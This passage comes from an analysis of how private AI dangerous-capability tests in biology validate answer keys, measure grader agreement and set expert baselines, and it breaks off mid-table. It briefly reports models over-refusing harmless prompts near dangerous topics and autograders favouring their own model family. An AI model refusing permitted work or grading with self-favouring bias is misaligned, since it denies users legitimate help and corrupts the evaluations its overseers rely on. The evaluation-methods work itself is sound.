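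Chance in the 2024 sample can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If the error rate was already 42% in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. That estimate may be a little low, since the builders added problems after 2024 and the later audit may have counted smaller faults. But the reviewers very likely missed many errors.

FrontierMath's reviewers probably missed errors because they were reading the author's solution. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, so few reviewers are likely to have solved one from scratch. An argument with one bad step can look convincing to an expert who is following along.

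Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that human teams in a competition solved between 13% and 26% of the problems they were given. With success rates that low, a blind validator's failure to match the key would have been almost no evidence against it. But the builders designed the problems so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A matching answer would therefore have been excellent evidence that the key was right, and if two validators had reached the same different answer, that would have been excellent evidence that it was wrong.

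The physics audit came closest to having second experts answer items without seeing the key. The auditors did not have the official answers to CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, so they worked out their own. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges before running out of people and expertise, and kept 54.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 56 challenges when the team graded it against these new answers, with the questions still in their original wording. Its published score on all 70 was 32%. The team attributes most of the gap to differences in how the two evaluations graded answers. Wrong official answers could also have contributed, but only someone who holds the official answers can measure how much. The owner of a withheld test has them, so it could compare them with the validators' finished answers in an afternoon.

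### Approval by consensus

Some test builders ask a group of experts to approve each item instead of answering it. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) used this method for a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if the reviewers reached a consensus. The team then added prompts to fill gaps in coverage, and these went through the same process.

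The BioTIER prompts fall into three sets. Models should refuse 249 for everyone, and refuse another 149 for the general public but answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them. The "key" for a prompt is the set it belongs to, which is partly a policy decision. Consensus is a sensible way to make such decisions, but less so for factual questions such as what caused a band on a gel.

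When reviewers sort the prompts together, the finished test doesn't show how close each decision was. A prompt that everyone immediately placed in the same set looks the same as one they argued over for an hour. If each expert had first sorted the prompts alone, without seeing the author's choice, the team would know which ones were contested.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that when cautious models wrongly refused a harmless prompt, the prompt was usually close to the boundary with dangerous topics. SecureBio treats these refusals as errors of judgement by the models. If experts who sorted the prompts blind also disagreed about them, some of the refusals would be hard to call errors.

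*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, required each of its 750 research tasks to have either an answer that reviewers could verify or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. A group of 173 scientists wrote the tasks for an OpenAI test. Another 453 experts later rated them, and 96.5% agreed that the tasks rested on appropriate evidence or expert consensus.

The reviewers averaged 12 years of experience, but the 96.5% approval rating doesn't measure how many rubrics are correct. An expert can recognise a task as realistic and well founded without noticing that one of its 25 scoring points is wrong. FrontierMath's first reviewers were also experts, and they approved many faulty problems.

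### Checking only a sample

Having experts check only a sample of the items takes less of their time. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,000 lab protocols, each with one deliberate error, such as a missing step or the wrong temperature. The test had 500 protocols for each of four error types. Five reviewers with doctorates and around three to five years of lab experience checked 20% of each type, or 400 protocols in all.

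The reviewers could see the recorded answers. They checked that the error matched its stated type and location, that the correction gave a coherent protocol, and that the rest of the protocol was unchanged. They received $5 per protocol, about three minutes' pay at GPQA's rate.

Sampling makes sense for this test because the builders planted the errors themselves and know what they changed, and a fault in their method would probably show up in many protocols. But each key in a withheld biology test may depend on a single author's experience, so finding that one author's keys are sound reveals little about another's.

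A sample also leaves many items unchecked. If reviewers checked 100 of 500 protocols and found no faults, about 13 of the other 400 could still be faulty without making that result very surprising, and nobody would know which ones. Thirteen faulty items out of 500 would barely change an average score, though, and reviewers can check every item in the shortest withheld tests.

### What happens to disputed items

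The simplest rule is to drop every item that a validator rejects. This works well with the stronger validator from the earlier example. Out of 100 items, 72 sound ones and an average of 0.5 wrong ones remain. With the weaker validator, about 20 items remain, and the owner has discarded 70 sound items to remove 9 or 10 wrong ones.

The rule also changes what the test measures, since validators are most likely to get items wrong when few people have the knowledge they test. Suppose 50 sound items are about common techniques, which validators get right 90% of the time, and 50 are about rare hands-on knowledge, which they get right 30% of the time. Dropping every item that validators get wrong leaves 45 items on common techniques and 15 on rare knowledge, so rare knowledge falls from half of the test to a quarter.

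A model with the same abilities as those validators would score 60% on the full set and 75% on the filtered one. A model that was right 90% of the time on both kinds of item would score 90% on either set. Filtering therefore shrinks the gap between the two models from 30 points to 15. This makes the test worse at identifying a model that knows what only a few specialists know, which is the model the owner of a dangerous-capability test most needs to find.

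OpenAI faced this trade-off with TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical lab skills. Wallace and colleagues asked experts with PhDs to write out protocols they had used in the lab and that could not be found online. A protocol from a publication qualified only if the expert had significantly changed at least several steps. For each protocol, the expert wrote three short-answer questions, each describing the result of an imagined mistake in a step. The mistakes involve physical details, such as how to break up a tissue sample.

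These questions are prone to the same fault as the PCR item, because two different mistakes can produce the same result. The author knows which mistake they had in mind, but a validator might name another that fits equally well. The experts submitted more than 100 protocols and checked the quality of each other's work. OpenAI then cut the set by hand to 52 protocols with 156 questions. The cut may have removed mostly careless work, or unusual techniques that the other experts didn't recognise, and it is difficult to tell which from the number of protocols dropped.

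OpenAI then asked 12 independent experts to answer one question from each protocol. Each had a PhD in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering and at least a year of lab experience. Models answer the same 52 questions, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as its threshold.

The 12 people answered questions to provide a human score for comparison, but their answers could also serve as a blind check of the keys. If several of them independently gave the same answer and it differed from the key, the key would be worth rechecking. The other 104 questions did not get this check.

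Repairing an item preserves more of the test than dropping it. In the physics audit, the team excluded the 86 faulty questions from HLE's physics section, which left 116. For CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in the theory of solids and liquids, the auditors rewrote the question or corrected the answer wherever they could. They repaired 29 problems and excluded only one. In most of the examples they give, they added a missing condition or made a convention explicit, much like adding the length of the band to the PCR item.

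Repairing an item takes longer, and it isn't always possible. When the author insists the key is right, two validators think it is wrong, and nobody has published on the question, the adjudicator may have no good basis for deciding. Running the experiment would settle some of these cases, but for the most dangerous items that could be unsafe or illegal.

The owner can move such items to a separate group instead of deleting them, as the HLE-Verified team did with the questions it could not resolve. It can then report a model's score both with and without them. The dispute affects the decision only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the safety threshold. In that case, the owner has good reason to look for another specialist, or to assume the worse result until it finds one.

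## What does agreement between graders show?

Even when a key is right, someone has to decide whether a free-text answer matches it. The PCR item's key is "contaminated reagent", and "stray template in the water" means much the same but shares no words with it. If a model answers "contamination, or possibly primer-dimer", one biologist might accept the hedged answer and another might not.

Multiple-response tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test avoid this problem, because software can compare the chosen statements with the key. The problem is worse for longer answers. Tasks in OpenAI's LifeSciBench average 25 scoring points, and Liu and colleagues pass a response if it earns 70% of the marks. A grader who is slightly stricter about two or three points can turn a pass into a fail.

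Test owners can measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent graders give the same answer the same score. High agreement shows the graders apply the rubric the same way, but they could all still be wrong.

### How blinded grading works

The graders first practise on sample answers and discuss their differences. A coordinator then mixes the models' answers with any human ones, removes anything that identifies their source, and puts them in random order. The random order prevents graders who become stricter as they tire from penalising whichever group comes last. At least two people grade each answer separately, and the coordinator calculates their agreement before they discuss their grades and move on to adjudication.

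*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Non-experts wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials, some with a model's help and some with only a search engine. To hide which plans had a model's help, staff removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me" before any expert saw them. A grader who uses chatbots every day might still recognise their style.

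At least two technical experts and two specialists in security or terrorism scored each plan. If scores differed by 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on an estimated probability, another expert also scored the plan. The final score was the average of all the ratings, so adding an expert reduced the weight of each earlier rating but didn't resolve the disagreement.

The 30-point trigger was also loose for the decision it supported. One criterion for biology was whether the plans' average chance of causing mass casualties reached 4%. Two experts could have put the same plan's chance at 1% and 29% without triggering another opinion.

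Some owners may prefer to drop the answers that graders can't agree on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of good practice in which three graders discuss their disagreements and exclude the 7% of responses they can't settle. This makes the remaining grades more consistent but, like dropping disputed items, it could remove an unconventional method that one grader recognises as workable and another doesn't.

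### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, pₒ, is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. It can be high by luck, since two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ aₖbₖ

Here aₖ and bₖ are the shares of answers that the first and second graders give grade k, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if they assigned grades at random at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

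Suppose two graders mark 100 answers as pass or fail and disagree about ten of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Most answers pass | Half the answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the answer | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail it | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
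| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |

In the first case each grader passes 90 answers, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. In the second case each passes 50, so pₑ is 0.50 and κ is 0.80.

Cohen's kappa works for two graders. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, and it can also handle partial credit and missing grades:

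α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two grades for the same answer. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two grades in the whole set, whichever answers they belong to. If some answers have more grades than others, the average needs weights. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between 7 and 8 on a ten-point rubric counts for much less than one between 2 and 8.

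### Tests that nearly every model passes or fails

The low kappa in the first case reflects a real weakness. The graders agree on most passes, which are easy, but when one grader fails an answer, the other agrees only half the time.

On a dangerous-capability test, weak models fail most items and pass a few. The test's owner is looking for the passes, but raw agreement can be high even when graders disagree about which answers pass. In BioLP-bench, for example, models have to find the mistake that would ruin a lab protocol. Four models that Meta tested scored between 12.5% and 25%. An autograder that failed every answer would agree with a perfect grader on 75% to 87.5% of those answers, but its kappa would be zero.

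A low kappa on a lopsided test can also be due to chance, because it depends on so few answers. With 100 answers, a rough 95% interval for the first kappa in the table runs from 0.12 to 0.77, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 for the second. The owner can estimate kappa more precisely by checking the graders on a sample with similar numbers of good and bad answers, perhaps from both strong and weak models. That estimate describes how well the graders tell good answers from bad, and the owner shouldn't present it as the agreement on the real test.

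Neither statistic shows whether the graders would give a model the same total score. In the first case, both graders give a score of 90% because their disagreements cancel out. Suppose instead that the first grader passed all ten disputed answers. The scores would be 95% and 85%, which could fall on opposite sides of a safety threshold. Yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.46, and alpha would stay at 0.45.

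Correlation, another common measure of agreement, can fail to show that one grader is stricter than the other. If one grader marks every answer ten points lower than the other does, their scores still correlate perfectly. An owner who publishes a kappa or a correlation should therefore also publish each grader's average score.

### When graders agree on the wrong score

Suppose 100 people answer the PCR item as originally written, without the length of the band. Sixty answer "contamination" and 40 answer "primer-dimer", which is also defensible. The rubric gives credit only for contamination by stray DNA, so two careful graders pass the same 60 answers and fail the same 40. Their kappa is 1, even though 40% of the grades are unfair.

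The owner could change the rubric to accept any answer that explains how the band's length would settle the matter. Graders would then have to judge whether each explanation was good enough, and would sometimes disagree. Kappa might fall to 0.8 even though the grades had become much fairer, so an owner who cared only about agreement would keep the bad rubric.

If three graders are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. But if they all follow a rubric that is wrong on some point, the vote will be wrong on it too. The same problem can affect the three AI judges that Reflection AI used for the World-Class Biology test.

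Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored zero on OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Any two graders would agree that a refusal earns no marks, but the zero doesn't measure the model's knowledge. A version that OpenAI trained to comply and to be better at biology scored higher than the human experts.

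Experts from different fields can also reach different conclusions about the same work. In the Amazon study, the technical experts on average gave a model-assisted biological plan a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while the security specialists gave it 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which put the model below their 4% threshold. The average of the two panels, about 11%, would have put it well above. The choice of figure didn't decide the overall result, because the biological plans also missed other criteria. Close agreement within either panel would not have shown which panel was right.

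Graders are well placed to notice a bad rubric, but they need a way to report it. The owner can ask them to apply the rubric as written and separately flag any answer they think deserved a different score. The owner can also have another expert grade a small sample without the rubric. Some faults are simple, such as refusing credit for a correct quantity given in different units. McCaslin and colleagues report that one team at the research organisation RAND began with overly rigid criteria for its biology questions and corrected them over several rounds.

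### Checking an AI grader

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use autograders. To check one, the owner has several experts grade a sample of answers blind, then compares the autograder with the experts and the experts with each other. The second comparison is essential because if two experts agree with a kappa of only 0.6, an autograder can't be expected to agree with either of them much better than that.

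In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians judged whether responses met particular criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares Google's Gemma-4-31B model with the physicians on 29,511 of these judgements, each made by two to five physicians. It uses macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well just by choosing the more common label. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against one another.

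By this measure Gemma was as good as another physician, but it was not interchangeable with OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1. With Gemma grading, gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported on the full test, 11.6 points higher on the hard section, and 6.4 points lower on another section. Rerunning the model may account for some of the difference, but no single correction would remove the shifts because they go in both directions.

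A safety threshold chosen with one autograder may be wrong for another. A developer that replaces its autograder should run the old and new versions on the same stored answers, including some that experts have graded, before comparing scores across model reports.

RAND has done the most relevant work in biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported early signs that their autograder had reached "parity with human experts" and called for a more rigorous study. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) then tested several autograders on BioTAQ, RAND's private set of 48 long-form biology questions. Three biologists with doctorates had graded one answer to each question, and the team treated the average of their grades as the correct grade.

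The best autograder, GPT-4.1 with the experts' rubric, was off by an average of 12% of the scale. Three research assistants with little training in biology were off by 18.7%. Once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The autograder cost less than a thousandth as much.

How much a 12% error affects the total score depends on whether the errors run in the same direction. If the errors on the 48 questions were independent and as often too high as too low, the total would typically be off by only about two points, but if they were all too high or all too low, it would be off by 12. The answers also all came from Mistral-7B, a small and now very old model, so the result may not hold for the longer, more convincing answers of a leading model.

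An average error can also make a bad grader look good, as raw agreement can. RAND tried its autograders on TwistDNA, a private test of whether models can order DNA through a supplier's software. Four models, each using automatically tuned instructions, had the same error of 18.8%, probably because they gave every attempt the same grade. An owner should therefore also report the error a grader would get by giving every answer the average score.

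Autograders have some known biases:

- They tend to favour answers from their own model family. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview graded the long-form threat questions for OpenAI's models and for rivals such as DeepSeek R1. Any favouritism would have exaggerated what gpt-oss added to the risk from existing models, which at least errs on the side of caution.
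- They can favour longer answers. Human experts often write less than models do, so this could make the experts look worse than they are.
- When they compare two answers, the order can affect which one they prefer. Grading each answer separately avoids this.

Breaking the rubric into separate questions helps some autograders more than others. On BioTAQ, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, but GPT-4.1 did no better and perhaps slightly worse. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of adapting published lab protocols, uses this method with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. A comparison of two grader models found no significant difference in scores. This is reassuring about the choice of grader, but it can't replace a comparison with experts, because two models could easily share a misunderstanding.

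### Which biology tests have published figures

The table covers private tests and studies, along with LifeSciBench, whose public release OpenAI says it may limit for safety and other reasons.

| Test or study | Who grades | Published evidence on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's BioTAQ | AI, checked against three experts | Average error of 12% for the best autograder |
| RAND's TwistDNA | AI, checked against one expert per attempt | Average error of 3.8% for the best autograder |
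| OpenAI's long-form threat questions | AI, checked against one expert | A statement that OpenAI checked agreement, with no figure |
| OpenAI's LifeSciBench | AI, with experts checking a sample | A list of the statistics compared, without the results |
| Amazon's study of attack plans | Four to six experts per plan | Rules for adjudication and averages for each panel, but no kappa or alpha |
| Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions | Outside experts | A warning of "low scoring reliability" |
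| Reflection AI's trial with novices | One expert per plan | None possible, because nobody graded a plan twice |

RAND's figures compare an autograder with experts but don't show how often the experts agreed with one another. If the three BioTAQ biologists often disagreed, their average is an unreliable standard, and an autograder could differ from it by 12% and still be no worse than one of them. On TwistDNA, a single biologist graded each attempt, so the autograder may have just learned that person's grading habits, or may have been marked down for not sharing them.

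Reflection AI's trial had only 20 participants, so a second expert could have graded every plan at little extra cost. For most of the other tests, the owners already have the grades and need only calculate kappa from them. Secrecy is a poor reason for leaving kappa out because, unlike a rubric or a sample answer, it reveals nothing that could help someone build a weapon.

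## How well do human experts do on these tests, and what does their score prove?

A model's score on a secret test means little on its own, because readers can't see how hard the questions are. Test owners therefore give the same test to qualified people and publish their score as an expert baseline. Developers also use baselines to set safety thresholds. As Reed and colleagues point out, a model score below the experts' is a natural reason to rule out a risk.

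Experts do badly on most of these tests:

| Test | Format | Kind of baseline | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Multiple-response | Mean | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Multiple-response | Median | About 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | Median | About 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Written answers | Mean | About 14% |
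| ABC-Bench (three tasks) | Programming, with partial credit | Mean | 20% to 33% |
| OpenAI's long-form threat questions | Written answers | Approximate | 20% |
| OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA | Short answers | 80th percentile | 54% |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | Multiple-choice | Consensus | 80% |

A low baseline makes models look impressive, but it could also be a sign that some of the answer keys are wrong.

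### How the experts took the tests

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own sub-specialties, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning in the sciences. The experts had not helped to write or review the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

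ABC-Bench, a SecureBio test of three biology tasks that involve programming, has a more fully documented expert baseline. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited people with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python, and checked their CVs. Between 9 and 13 experts completed each task, with a five-hour limit per task, and the experts spent 175 hours in total. They received $200 per task for a reasonable effort, or roughly $40 an hour.

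Liu and colleagues suspect their baseline understates what experts can do. A biologist would normally do some of this work with a dedicated design tool or by hand, but the test required code, and several experts made programming errors. The team also thinks feedback after the first task would have helped the experts use their time better on the next one.

The experts' scores varied widely. The highest of the three averages was 0.33 out of 1, with a standard error of 0.12. For 12 people, that gives a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.59, so a model that scored 0.5 could be well above or slightly below the average expert.

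### An average expert, a top expert or a group

A mean score describes a typical expert, and an 80th-percentile score describes someone who did better than four-fifths of the group. A consensus baseline is the score an imaginary test-taker would get by always giving the experts' most common answer. These three scores can differ a lot, even for the same experts on the same questions.

The 80% expert score on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test is a consensus score. If 11 experts are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, more than half of them will be right on about 75% of the questions. The most common answer will be right a little more often, because the wrong answers are split among several options. An 80% consensus score could therefore come from experts who average only about 60% individually.

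A model that scores 70% on this set might beat every individual expert and still fall short of the baseline. One remedy is to have the model answer each question several times and take its most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on the tacit-knowledge set and it did not raise the score, probably because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, while different experts make different ones.

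OpenAI can also use the consensus score to find answer keys to re-check, because on a fifth of the questions the experts' most common answer differed from the key. The questions where the experts' top choice led by a wide margin should be re-checked first.

A percentile estimated from a small group is imprecise. OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which in practice depends on the third- and fourth-best scores. The true 80th percentile among all such experts could easily be as low as this group's middle score or as high as its top score, and even that range would miss it about 9% of the time.

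ABC-Bench shows how unstable percentiles can be. On one task, a model that averaged 0.76 was in the 92nd percentile of the 12 experts, while Kimi K2.5, which averaged 0.75, was in the 58th. Four of the experts apparently scored nearly the same as these models.

The choice of baseline also affects which models are flagged as dangerous. If the threshold is the experts' 80th percentile, about four-fifths of the experts would fall below it. A model that matched the average PhD virologist would be judged safe, even though such a virologist could greatly help someone planning an attack. AI Frontiers warns that some company thresholds are already so high that real virologists would count as "not concerning enough". For a test meant to rule out expert-level help, the mean or median is a more cautious threshold.

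### How format changes the comparison

Experts scored 22% on the multiple-response version of the virology test, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Comparing the experts' 22% with o3's 59% on the easier single-choice version would make o3's lead appear to be 37 points instead of 22.

This mistake is easy to make. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a single-choice virology score without a human baseline. Reed and colleagues added one to show readers what was missing, but the only available figure was for the harder format, so they had to include a warning.

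A test's format also affects human scores. According to AI Frontiers, experts averaged 79% on the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. On OpenAI's short-answer version, the 80th-percentile expert scored 54%. The two groups of experts were different, but an 80th percentile should normally be higher than an average, so the short-answer format is probably much harder. Without options to choose from, an expert has to think of the mistake in the protocol instead of recognising it, and a grader may reject a reasonable answer.

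Multiple-response scoring can also widen the differences between models' scores. Meta tested four models on its private biology knowledge set, which has 200 single-answer questions and 100 with several correct answers. Scores ranged from 69.5% to 76.5% on the single-answer questions and from 28.7% to 42.2% on the multiple-response ones. The gap between the best and worst model nearly doubled, though format may not explain the whole change because the questions were different.

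### Why did virologists average only 22%?

Strict scoring is a large part of the explanation, because one misjudged statement loses the whole mark. If every question had seven statements, the middle of the VCT's range, and a person's chance of judging each one correctly were the same, the published scores would correspond to these rates:

| Who answered | Questions fully correct | Implied share of statements judged correctly |
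|---|---|---|
| Someone tossing a coin for each statement | 0.8% | 50% |
| Novices with internet access | 5% | 65% |
| Virologists with internet access | 22% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 44% | 89% |
| Best open-weight model in late 2026 (text-only questions) | 56% | 92% |

A virologist who is right about four statements out of five clearly knows the subject. The model o3 scored twice as high as the experts, which corresponds to eight more correct statements in every hundred. These figures are rough because real statements vary in difficulty and the groups did not all answer the same questions.

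The novices' 5% comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave ten people with little or no biology training up to 90 minutes per question. The virologists scored four times as much in a third of the time or less. They would not have had this advantage if the answer keys were mostly arbitrary, so the test measures something that virologists know.

The best model scores also limit how many answer keys can be wrong. On the 107 text-only questions in the test's second version, experts scored 21.1%, and GLM-5.2, the best model that Reflection AI tested, scored 56.4%. A model rarely matches a wrong key in this format unless it makes the same mistake as the question's author or has seen the key. If neither happened often, at most about 44% of the keys are wrong. Even if 44% were wrong, the experts would have been right on only 37% of the questions with correct keys (21.1/56.4).

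So wrong answer keys can't be the main reason for the low score, but there could still be many of them. If 18% of the keys were wrong, as reviewers' objections to biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam might suggest, removing those questions would raise the experts' score only from 22% to about 27%. Because the difference is so small, the experts' score is a poor test of whether there are wrong keys.

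The other possible causes are narrow specialisation, hard questions and lack of effort. A virologist may know a virus well but never have used the technique in the question. The test's owner could separate these explanations with some extra data:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Strict scoring | Experts judge most statements correctly, and their scores rise sharply with partial credit |
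| Narrow specialisation | The same people do much better on techniques they have used themselves |
| Hard questions | People who have used the technique also fail, but accept the key once they see the author's reasoning |
| Lack of effort | Scores rise when the owner offers a bonus for correct answers |
| Wrong keys | People who have used the technique agree on a different answer, and still reject the key after reading the author's reasoning |

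The owner can check the first explanation without recruiting anyone, provided it kept the experts' answers. Zhang and colleagues already use a form of partial credit for novices, counting how many statements a person would have to add or remove to match the key. To check the second, the owner would also need to ask experts, "Have you done this yourself?" Testing the effect of bonuses requires a new trial that randomly selects who is offered one.

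Asking experts how confident they are would help less. In the same study, novices without AI who said they were 100% sure were right only about 35% of the time. Experts may judge themselves better, but a test's owner should check whether they do before treating a confident objection as evidence that the answer key is wrong.

My best reading of these figures would put strict scoring first and the difficulty of the techniques second.

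### How licensing exams re-check their keys

Exams for doctors, nurses and other professions have a way to find doubtful keys that does not start with an expert reading every item. It relies on two statistics. An item's difficulty is the share of test-takers who get it right. Its discrimination is how much better strong test-takers do on it than weak ones:

D = p(strong) − p(weak)

Here p(strong) and p(weak) are the shares of the highest and lowest scorers on the whole exam who get the item right. D is clearly positive on a good item. If it is negative, the highest scorers get the item right less often than the lowest scorers, and the answer key may be wrong.

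Suppose 1,000 biology students take an exam that includes the PCR item in its original form, without the length of the band. The results for the strongest and weakest quarters might look like this:

| Answer | Strongest quarter | Weakest quarter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated reagent (the key) | 40% | 65% | −25 points |
| Primer-dimer | 55% | 15% | +40 points |
| Anything else | 5% | 20% | −15 points |

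About half the students chose the keyed answer, so the item's difficulty looks normal. But its discrimination is negative, because weaker students remembered the textbook answer while stronger ones thought of primer-dimer. The reviewer can also see from the table which alternative answer to consider.

Exam organisers can make these calculations after the exam but before releasing the results, a step known as key validation. They flag items that very few people got right, items with low or negative discrimination, and wrong options that attracted the strongest candidates. Subject experts then re-read the flagged items and decide whether to correct the key, accept a second answer or drop the item from scoring. Many exams also include unscored new items so that organisers can check their statistics before counting them towards candidates' scores.

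Key validation misses mistakes that the strongest candidates share with the item's author. It is also of little use for an item that nobody gets right, since the item's discrimination is zero whether the key is wrong or the knowledge is extremely rare. The most specialised items in a hazardous-biology test are likely to be of this kind.

### Why a dozen experts are too few

On a test where experts average 22%, only two or three of 12 experts will get a typical item right. If all the items were equally hard, all 12 would miss about one sound item in 20 by chance. Comparing the strongest quarter of the experts with the weakest would mean comparing three people with three others.

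The correlation between getting an item right and the score on the rest of the test uses everyone's answers, but it is still imprecise when there are few test-takers. If the true correlation for a sound item is 0.3, a respectable value, the measured correlation would usually be between 0.24 and 0.36 with 1,000 test-takers, but could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.75 with 12.

Now suppose that 10 keys in a 100-item test are wrong, and that the true correlation is −0.2 for those items and 0.3 for the other 90. If the owner flags every item with a negative correlation, the results would be roughly as follows:

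| Number of test-takers | Wrong keys flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 90 |
| 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |

With 12 experts, fewer than a third of the flagged items have a wrong key, and three items with wrong keys go unflagged. Starting with the flagged items would still be better than starting with a random sample, but the owner couldn't drop items just because they were flagged.

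Reducing the chance of a false flag to 2.5% would take about 43 experts per item. At 15 to 30 minutes per question, they would need 1,075 to 2,150 hours in total to check the 100-question HPCT. At the $100 an hour that GPQA paid, this would cost about $108,000 to $215,000. A leading developer could afford that amount, but it would have to find 43 people who know each technique and show every one of them the hazardous items.

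The existing baselines are even less suitable than a group of 12 would be. SecureBio gives each expert questions that match their expertise, which is sensible for measuring what specialists know. But fewer people then answer each question, and the experts' total scores come from different questions, so an expert with a low total may simply have had a harder set.

A few experts can still help check the answer keys if the test's owner looks for answers they agree on, as in blinded re-answering. Agreement matters because a lone objection from an expert who gets most sound items wrong is weak evidence that the key is wrong.

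### Time, pay and secret use of AI

Experts who take these tests today can also cheat by asking an AI model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of online surveys, cites earlier estimates that between 5% and 35% of respondents use AI. Biologists may be more honest than people who fill in surveys for a dollar or two, but their questions are much harder, which may make cheating more tempting.

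If a share s of the experts copy their answers from a model, the measured baseline is:

b = (1 − s)h + sm

If experts working honestly would average 22%, but a fifth of them copy answers from a model that scores 56%, the experts' average rises to about 29% and the model's lead over them shrinks from 34 points to 27. This cheating makes models look safer, and the effect grows as models improve. Experts who paste secret questions into a chatbot also leak them.

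Liu and colleagues hired their experts through the freelance site Upwork and checked for AI use with the site's screenshot feature and by comparing submissions with models' answers. The comparison works for computer code, where a copied solution may have recognisable quirks, but is of little use for multiple-choice questions, because an honest correct answer looks the same as a copied one.

An ordinary web search can now show an AI-written answer, so Zhang and colleagues told the participants who weren't allowed AI to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The study's platform recorded every use of the models it hosted, but the team could not rule out that people used other models elsewhere. Most participants answering the written questions worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

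The experts also had less reason to try hard. A bonus for correct answers encourages both effort and cheating, so a test owner who offers one also needs to supervise the experts. The simplest way is to have them work in a supervised room on computers that block AI tools. This also protects the questions from leaking, though fewer specialists will be willing to take part if they have to travel.

Time limits can distort the comparison too. Fifteen minutes may be enough to recognise a familiar problem but not to find an obscure paper about it. A short limit is reasonable if a developer wants to know whether a model can replace a helpful colleague, but the limit should be much longer if the developer wants to know what a determined expert could work out. A test's owner could record each expert's answer after 15 minutes and again after two hours, then publish both scores.

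Readers can only judge these choices if reports describe them. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a checklist for human baselines. It asks developers to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- how they scored, with a reason for any summary figure that differs from the one used for the model
- how the human test differed from the model's test
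- what conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use

Many test builders in other fields leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests of models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit.

Reports also tend to leave out the uncertainty in the human score. On the HPCT, Meta reports 31.2%, plus or minus 7.8 points, for its own model and 31.0%, plus or minus 0.0, for the experts. A margin of zero can't be right for a group of people who each answered some of the questions. The model could be several points better or worse than the experts, though Meta describes it as roughly on a par with them.

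### When every model beats the experts

In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of them scored far above the experts on all four of SecureBio's question sets:

| Test | Experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
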